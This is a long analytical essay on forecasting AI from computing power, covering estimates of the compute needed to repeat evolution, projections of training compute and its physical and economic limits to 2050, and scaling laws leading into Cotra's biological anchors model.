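Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead of connections. They assumed that each of the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, then multiplied by ten to account for other animals, for a total of 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. They considered models of a neuron that need from about 1 FLOP/s to about 10<sup>10</sup>. They wrote that a computer would need between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

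The lower figure seems to be a slip. At 1 FLOP/s each, 10<sup>25</sup> neurons simulated at a billion times their natural speed would need 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s. With that correction, the total for the year is between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP, so Cotra's estimate is slightly below this range. The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and the power of ordinary computers was growing tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would take 120 years to reach the corrected lower speed and nearly 190 to reach the upper one. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough without large reductions in the computation needed.

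Another method starts from energy. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe a calculation by the researcher Ege Erdil. The earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year, nearly all of it sunlight. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, gives the least energy that a computer must use to erase one binary digit:

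energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is a constant of nature and *T* is the temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the earth's energy budget would allow about 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a year. Erdil reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude because the earth is a hundred times warmer than 3 degrees, a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems fall far short of the theoretical limit, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. This left 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years.

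Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain, assuming that people do more computation per joule than the earth does on average. Their upper bounds were 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, a little below Cotra's estimate, and their best guesses were about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>37</sup>.

These bounds are difficult to reproduce. A brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the earth's energy would support 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, about three million times their higher bound. Their totals must therefore include other large, unexplained reductions. Cotra's figure is physically possible, however, because 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s at the brain's efficiency would take about 200 gigawatts, less than two millionths of the power available.

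### Improving on natural selection

All these totals describe what evolution did, and a deliberate search could be much cheaper. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, considered how to evolve intelligence in a simulated world with 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, as part of a wider thought experiment about having a trillion times more compute. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) Starting from Cotra's estimate, he needed to be a million times more efficient than evolution, and he suggested several ways to save compute:

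- Start from advanced animals, such as large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually.
- Remove the costs of a large brain, such as the energy it uses and the difficulty of giving birth to a big-headed infant. Animals could also come back to life after dying, or pass on part of what they had learned to their offspring.
- Intervene for the good of the species. The designers could stop wasteful contests such as the one for bigger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and disrupt a species that had stopped improving.
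- Select for intelligence directly, for example with machines that dispense food to animals that solve puzzles. Kokotajlo compared this to dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than evolution in the wild.

He put a number only on the first of these, which he thought might reduce the computation by one or two orders of magnitude. The reduction could be larger if the simulation also left out the worms. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million. Simulating ten million brains of human size for six million years, roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, would take 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, about 50,000 times less than Cotra's total. But the simulation would have to start with a working ape brain, and nobody knows how to write one. This approach needs less computation because it starts with knowledge that evolution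 had to discover, so it doesn't help a project that has only computing power.

Freeing simulated animals from the need to feed large brains also has a drawback, because the computer has to run every neuron. By Cotra's figures, simulating one human brain takes as much computation as simulating 100 billion nematodes.

Selecting directly for intelligence is a more promising way to reduce the computation. In nature, a cleverer animal may still die young from disease or bad weather, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation that increases an animal's offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. A fair test of ability would lose fewer good mutations. Cotra also thought that natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depends on food and space. Shulman and Bostrom added that much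 natural selection is for traits an engineer can ignore, such as resistance to parasites, and that a short test of an animal's abilities could replace the simulation of its whole life. They thought the total saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no good basis for choosing among these. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, still two billion times the compute that trained Grok 4. With a saving of 25, the total falls to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which a video game card can do in minutes. Nobody has evolved a human-level intelligence with so little computation, so savings that large are not available with known methods.

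### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's estimate covers only the computation for animals' brains. A simulation of evolution would also have to compute their bodies, food, weather and rivals, which the physical world provided without any computation. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of how much computation this would take, and they differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude.

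The forecaster Nuño Sempere used existing simulations to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft does about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, and one used to simulate the earth's atmosphere did about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Running either for a billion years would take between 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which is negligible compared with the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP for the brains. But these figures are for a single machine, which would have to simulate the surroundings of 10<sup>21</sup> animals at once. If every nematode needed surroundings as detailed as one game of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains.

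At the other extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating living things atom by atom, because evolution acts on molecules of DNA. He assumed one FLOP per second for each atom in ten billion people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. This gave 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that even one FLOP per second per atom was far too low.

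Shulman and Bostrom expected an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better and need less computation than one that closely resembled nature. This is plausible, but a simple world may reward only simple tricks. Someone would have to work out which features of the real world led to general intelligence, and Ahuja and Schmidt, who tried to specify the simplest adequate world, could not decide how detailed or how large it should be. Mapping an office task presents the same difficulty, but here the designer has to map enough of the world for general intelligence to be useful. Using robots in the real world would avoid the problem, but Shulman and Bostrom estimated that important steps in evolution might then take millions of years.

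### The observer selection effect

The argument also assumes that evolution would probably succeed again. Earth is the only planet where evolution is known to have produced human-level intelligence, and people could not have found themselves on a planet where it failed to do so.

Suppose a million planets have life. If intelligence evolves easily, say on half of them, 500,000 planets will have intelligent observers. If it takes a one-in-a-million accident, about one will. In both cases, every observer who studies their own planet's history will find that intelligence evolved there, so this finding can't be evidence that intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

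The compute needed depends heavily on how often evolution produces intelligence. If it does so half the time, a programmer repeating it will need two attempts on average, or 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. If it does so once in a million times, the average is 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. Erdil thought that correcting for this effect would probably add no more than six orders of magnitude, but he relied on a speculative model of how often civilizations arise in the universe. Shulman and Bostrom considered a case in which intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1,000</sup>. In that case, no possible computer could repeat the process.

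Some philosophers treat our existence as evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption is the principle that people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. In the example, the easy theory predicts 500,000 times as many planets with observers, so someone who first thought both theories equally likely should now favour it by 500,000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom noted that this reasoning can overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Anyone who accepts it and gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many such observers must also become certain of that universe. They therefore also asked what one could infer from the fossil record and living animals without this principle.

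### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Observers are guaranteed to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other branches of the family tree, so Moravec's examples of octopuses and crows still count as evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognize themselves in a mirror.

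Animals with these abilities evolved independently in several distant lines, an example of what biologists call convergent evolution. Their independent evolution is strong evidence that this part of the path, from a worm to such an animal, is not so hard. If it required a one-in-a-million accident, people would expect to find such animals only among their own relatives.

The evidence has two gaps. First, octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so if neurons were a lucky accident, all three lines benefited from it. Second, no other line has reached human-level intelligence. Humans may have prevented that by filling the niche first, but octopus and crow brains may also work in ways that don't lead to general intelligence, just as a chess program can beat every person at chess without being a step towards it.

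The timing of evolution offers another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Among the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, the proportion that finish within a fraction *f* of the period is

*f*<sup>*n*</sup>

Humans appeared after about 80% of the earth's habitable period. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, 21% of the planets where it evolved would get there that early, but with a hundred steps only about two in ten billion would. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

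However, the formula doesn't limit how hard each step was. A step that normally takes a trillion years looks the same as one that takes ten billion, because observers see only the cases where it happened in time. Three steps with a one-in-a-million chance each would multiply the average compute needed to repeat evolution by 10<sup>18</sup>. The effect on compute also depends on where the hard steps occurred. A simulation that begins with simple animals skips the origin of life, however unlikely that was. But if the unlikely step was the first nervous systems, a programmer who doesn't know what was special about them would have to repeat the search.

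### Evolution as an upper limit

Cotra used the computation needed to repeat evolution as a rough upper limit, though she did not expect anyone to do so. She estimated a roughly 90% chance that 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. Her forecast gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight and the anchors that required less computation 80%. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn reduced the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

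Her confidence came mainly from existing AI. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in training, which all the animals in her estimate together perform in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same comparison for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, which took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, equivalent to two seconds of evolution. They concluded, more sceptically, that FLOP may be a poor measure of what evolution did.

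Cotra's reason doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was, but it relies on a better algorithm as well as on computing power. When a neural network makes an error, its training method calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce that error, while evolution makes random changes and keeps those in the animals that survive. The comparison also leaves out part of what training required. AlphaStar began with recorded human games and GPT-4 with human writing, which exist only because evolution had already produced people.

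## Projecting computing power over decades, 2016 to 2026

How long compute keeps growing will determine whether anyone ever has the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in Cotra's estimate, or even the much smaller amounts in other forecasts. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Several trends produce that growth, and they can't all last for decades.

### The parts of a projection

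The compute that goes into one training run is

compute = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × share of the chips used × length of the run in seconds

For example, an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, cost about $30,000 and does up to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Three billion dollars would buy 100,000 of them. If half of these worked on one run for 100 days, they could do 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at top speed, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> if they averaged a third of that speed.

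| Part | Recent growth | What ends the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on chips | 2.5-fold a year | The size of the economy |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.5-fold a year | Physical limits |
| Share used for one run | Varies by developer | A share can't exceed 100% |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold a year | Chips and methods go out of date |

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), provides the figures for investment and computation per dollar. Computation per dollar has improved 1.5-fold a year for six decades, but investment has grown 2.5-fold a year for only one decade. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.75-fold growth in computation a year, close to the growth in the largest training runs.

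Some developers have increased their spending on compute faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Developers' share of the world's AI compute and the length of their training runs have much less room to grow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so using all of it would give them at most five times as much. If the trend in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* continues, the longest runs will last a full year around 2029. Developers have little reason to train for longer than that, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods.

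Only computation per dollar has a long record of steady growth, and without growth in spending, total compute grows much more slowly. Over twenty years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about a trillion, while 1.5-fold annual growth multiplies it by about 3,300.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) is a simple projection of training compute over 20 to 50 years. It starts from 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumes that a dollar will eventually buy between 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It multiplies this by a budget between $1 billion, about the cost of a large physics project, and $100 billion, comparable to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The result is 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, and four of those six orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about price. By 2025, Grok 4's training run was already within a factor of 20 of the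 low end.

### How wide the error band becomes

Most projections extend a past rate of growth without testing how often such rates have held. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. (The journal version appeared in 2016.) They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

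log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost − average yearly fall + random shock

A shock in this model is permanent. If a factory fire makes chips 10% dearer than expected this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 10% too. The alternative is to draw a straight trend line and assume that costs return to it, which makes distant forecasts look too certain. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

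variance = *K*<sup>2</sup> × (τ + τ<sup>2</sup> / *m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a year's shock and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ in the brackets represents the shocks that will accumulate. The term τ<sup>2</sup> / *m* represents uncertainty about the average rate, and this term matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

Farmer and Lafond checked the method by taking six years of past costs at a time and forecasting up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what had happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than it predicts, because a year of rapidly falling costs tends to follow another. Allowing for this raises the variance by a factor of about 1.8 for transistors.

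The transistor record covers 38 years. The price fell by an average of 39% a year, with a *K* of 0.24. Those figures give the following forecasts:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 times cheaper | 15 to 1,500 times cheaper |
| 25 | 270,000 times cheaper | 3,900 to 18 million times cheaper |

Moravec's 1976 prediction of a thousandfold fall in ten years would be near the top of the ten-year band. After 25 years, the price of transistors could be about 70 times higher or lower than the central forecast, which equals eight and a half years of improvement at the average rate. Computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, so its central forecast is a 25,000-fold gain after 25 years. If computation per dollar is as volatile as the price of transistors, the band runs from 370-fold to 1.7 million-fold.

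These bands are probably too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they also found some evidence that progress was slower than the method predicted. A 25-year forecast also goes beyond the 20 years they tested.

The forecasts also depend on production continuing to grow. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with Wright's law, which predicts costs from the total number of units produced rather than the date. Their errors are usually similar in size and direction. Past data therefore give little guidance on whether chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate if demand for them stopped growing.

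Training compute is harder to project than chip prices because the record is short and growth depends on a few companies' decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that training compute has grown by an average of 4.5-fold a year since 2010, but for 2022 to 2024 it gives a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply compute by 58 and the higher rate by about 50 billion.

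### "AI and Compute" and its critics

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", shows the risk of projecting from a short record. From 1959 to 2012, the compute used for well-known AI results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year, and by AlphaGo Zero in 2017 it had increased 300,000-fold. OpenAI attributed this mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

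Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the growth in computing power used for the largest AI experiments. That computing power was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He therefore estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. A technology company that spent its whole $20 billion research budget on one experiment could spend 2,000 times as much, which would sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, and sustain it for 5 or 6 years. (An arithmetic error makes these times up to half a year too long.) Computing hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only 3 or 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend would end within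 about a decade unless the economy began to grow tenfold a year.

The trend ended almost at once. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, although the trend implied about ten. Cost can't have been the reason, because the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, thousands of times less than Carey's limit. A likelier explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was exceptional, because few projects without self-play could use so much compute at the time.

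In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that the growth rate could not last because training was expensive and AI chips were in limited supply. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* adds that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

They were right about the rate, but demand recovered. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, some 64 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier, or fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown four to five times a year since 2010. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, a training run in July 2025 would have used nearly 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much as Grok 4, which came out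 that month.

Even at the slower rate, training compute does not rise with every new model, and GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. A developer can use its extra chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* divides AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and inference. The largest training run therefore accounts for only part of the compute a company uses to improve its models.

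### The limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether developers could physically keep up fourfold growth until the end of the decade. That would mean a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030, ten thousand times larger than GPT-4's. It concluded that such a run would probably be possible, and that power would be the tightest limit, followed by chips. It also considered a shortage of training text, which was the most uncertain limit.

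| Limit | Supply available for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power at several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Communication delay | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

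**Power.** Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Power would therefore have to rise by a factor of

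5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

which comes to about 6 GW. The best-supplied American developer might have 8 GW. That figure assumes 30 GW for all AI data centres in the country, with a third of it in one company's hands and 80% of the company's share available for a single run.

The run would need chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2024. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and the packaging process that joins the memory to the processor.

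Communication delays limit the size of a training run. Training adjusts a model in steps, and each step has to wait for the result of the one before. Extra chips let each step cover more data, but they don't make signals travel faster. If the data centres were spread along an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each step would take at least 0.11 seconds, which leaves time for about 240 million steps in 300 days. At 60 million tokens (words or parts of words) per step, the model could learn from about 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Delays between the chips inside a data centre impose a similar limit.

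### Supply by late 2026

The supply of AI chips has so far kept up with the 2024 analysis, which assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these would make the computing power sold grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. Epoch AI has since measured 2.5-fold growth a year from 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google, with the combined power of 2 million H100s. Nvidia expected to sell no more than that many H100s in all of 2024. If Broadcom's shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, they alone would add up to 100 million H100 equivalents during 2029. Broadcom also shipped 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, so it must have found the necessary memory and packaging, though this may have left less for other companies.

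The largest data centres have grown faster still. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI opened Colossus 1 with about 100,000 H100s. At that pace, one site would have the equivalent of 20 million H100s by early 2029. Even with chips four times as efficient, it would need about 8.5 GW, well above the 5 GW that Epoch AI thought a single site could have by 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a similar projection from a 2025 Epoch AI paper, that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. Developers would probably have to divide the largest runs among several sites.

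Money has not yet been the limit. In 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, which would reach $200 billion after another 14 months of fourfold annual growth. But serving customers now requires the same chips as training. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for inference was growing much faster than the supply. Its 2024 estimate of 8 GW assumed that a company could use 80% of its computing power for one run. If only a third is available for training, the estimate falls to about 3.3 GW and the largest run to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, that is a delay of only about six months.

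Short pauses in training matter even less. A two-week pause makes the largest run on a given date about 5% smaller than it would have been, and a six-month pause halves it. A developer that keeps installing chips during the pause can make up much of the loss afterwards. A lasting change in investment would have a far greater effect. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that growth will continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

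Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. If runs grow fourfold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's supply must grow 1.6-fold each year, unless runs last longer or use the chips more efficiently. The share can't keep growing at that rate for long, because it would increase tenfold in five years.

### After 2030

Computation per dollar grows only 1.5-fold a year, so fourfold annual growth in computation requires spending on the largest run to rise about 2.7-fold a year. If the leading machine costs $200 billion in 2030, its successor in 2036 would cost more than $60 trillion at that rate, roughly what all the world's workers now earn in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow in the first half of the 2030s at the latest, unless the economy starts to grow much faster.

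Epoch AI points out that if AI could replace most human labour, investors would have good reason to spend trillions of dollars on chips, and standard economic models predict that economic growth could speed up tenfold or more. This is a reasonable argument about what would happen after machines reached human ability, but it is circular as support for a forecast that more compute will get them there, because it assumes that AI is already capable enough to justify the spending. CNAS, a Washington think tank, mentions that governments could also pay for larger training runs than companies can, and that fundamentally new kinds of computer could be developed.

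The cost of electricity may slow growth further. Chips' energy efficiency has grown 1.28-fold a year, but the computation a dollar buys has grown faster, so each dollar's worth of chips uses more electricity than before. Epoch AI estimated that supplying power for a training run added about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024 and would add 40% in 2030. If the same trends continued, power would cost as much as the chips by about 2038. From then on, growth in the computation a fixed budget could buy would gradually slow from 1.5-fold a year towards 1.28-fold.

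The table shows how much depends on these assumptions. Each row starts from a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030.

| What happens after 2030 | Growth a year | Largest run in 2040 (FLOP) | Largest run in 2050 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 4-fold | 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Spending levels off | 1.5-fold | 10<sup>31</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Spending and power level off | 1.28-fold | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

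If the old trend continued, compute would reach Cotra's estimate for evolution by about 2049. If spending stayed flat after 2030, it would not get there until the 2090s. If spending instead grew with the economy at 3% a year, the 2050 total would be less than twice the one in the middle row.

Genewein and colleagues are much more hopeful about a future without growth in investment. They expect the cost of a fixed AI task to still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. This figure includes both cheaper hardware and a threefold annual gain from better algorithms. Over ten years, hardware contributes a factor of 58 and algorithms about 59,000. Someone who used more computing power to make up for a weak algorithm, without improving it, would get only the factor of 58.

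### The energy needed for each operation

Chips can't become more energy-efficient forever. At room temperature, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. An H100 uses 700 watts to do 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per FLOP. If one 16-bit operation erases about a thousand bits, it must use at least 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. That leaves room for a 240,000-fold improvement, or 5.4 orders of magnitude.

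No practical chip could get that close, because random heat could flip a switch that uses so little energy. Each switch needs about 80 times the minimum energy to keep errors down to one in 10<sup>25</sup>, or roughly one every four months on a chip as fast as an H100. This reduces the possible improvement to about 3,000-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, before counting the energy needed to move data along wires. Improving 1.28-fold a year, chips would reach that limit about 32 years after the H100.

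The limit is not quite absolute. Using numbers with fewer digits reduces the energy per operation, if the algorithm can tolerate the lost precision. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Cooling the chips doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

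These figures rule out fourfold growth until 2050 for conventional 16-bit chips. Even at Landauer's minimum, a run of 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would take about 1,000 times the energy the world now uses in a year. With reliable switches, it would take about nine times the energy the earth receives from the sun in a year. The 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP that would be available in 2050 if spending levelled off in 2030 is physically much more plausible. If efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, the chips for a year-long run of that size would need about 15 GW.

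## Forecasts of machine intelligence from computing power, 2020 to 2026

To predict a date for machine intelligence from a projection of computing power, forecasters also need to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires. Moravec had based his estimate on the brain. In 2020 forecasters gained another kind of evidence when researchers measured how steadily language models improve as they grow.

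### Scaling laws for language models

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes. They found that if size and data grow in the right proportions, the loss depends on the training compute *C* in a simple way:

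loss = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.05</sup>

Here *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with a formula that separates the size of a model from the amount of text it learns from:

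loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, or roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP in total.

DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the second term of the formula is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Gopher used about as much compute as Chinchilla, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training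 data should grow in equal proportion.

With a hundred times more compute than Chinchilla, split equally between size and data, the loss would fall to 1.81. That halves the part of the loss that a better model can remove. In terms of probabilities the change looks small. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the right token, a loss of 1.81 to 16%, and the 1.69 that would remain with unlimited compute and data to 18%. (Other researchers later refitted the formula and got somewhat different constants, so these figures are approximate.)

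### From prediction to intelligence

Some researchers saw the scaling laws as a reason to expect general intelligence from scale, because predicting text can require almost any intellectual skill. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to multiply. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, without specific training for those tasks. The same training method had produced all these abilities, and according to the scaling laws, models trained this way would keep improving on larger computers.

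The blogger Gwern Branwen extrapolated from GPT-3's results and estimated that a network the size of the human brain would predict the next word as well as people do after about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP of training. The forecaster Lukas Finnveden thought the extrapolation odd. He estimated that 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP might be enough for human-level scores on the tests most like word prediction, if progress on them continued as before.

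But a lower loss is not the same as greater intelligence, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens require little thought. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model learns to multiply, and its probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, its loss falls by less than 0.0005. A scaling law can predict the average accurately without predicting whether or when a model will acquire a particular skill.

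Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people predicted the next token less accurately than even fairly small language models. Those models were far worse than people at most intellectual work, so matching human accuracy at prediction could not have been the threshold for general intelligence. A forecast based on a scaling law also needs an estimate of how large a model, or how low a loss, would be enough for general intelligence.

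### Cotra's model

Cotra took that estimate from biology. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would together be transformative. Her model compares two quantities for each year:

compute needed = compute needed with 2020 algorithms / improvement in algorithms since 2020

compute affordable = largest budget for a training run × FLOP per dollar

The chance that such a model is affordable by a given year is the chance that the first quantity is below the second.

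#### Compute needed with 2020 algorithms

Three of her six anchors start with a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra put the brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and raised this to 10<sup>16</sup> for a transformative model, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she inferred that the model would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. The compute for training it is

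training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*<sup>0.8</sup>

*F* is the computation for each second of experience, *P* is the number of parameters and *K* is a constant. The model needs *K* × *P*<sup>0.8</sup> separate lessons, an expression that comes from scaling laws and works out to about 10<sup>13</sup>.

*H* is the length of each lesson, which Cotra calls the effective horizon. It is how much experience the model needs before the training method can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A model that predicts text finds out after every word, but one that learns to manage long research projects might have to wait a year. With a horizon of 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours, the formula gives

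10<sup>16</sup> × 32,000 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP

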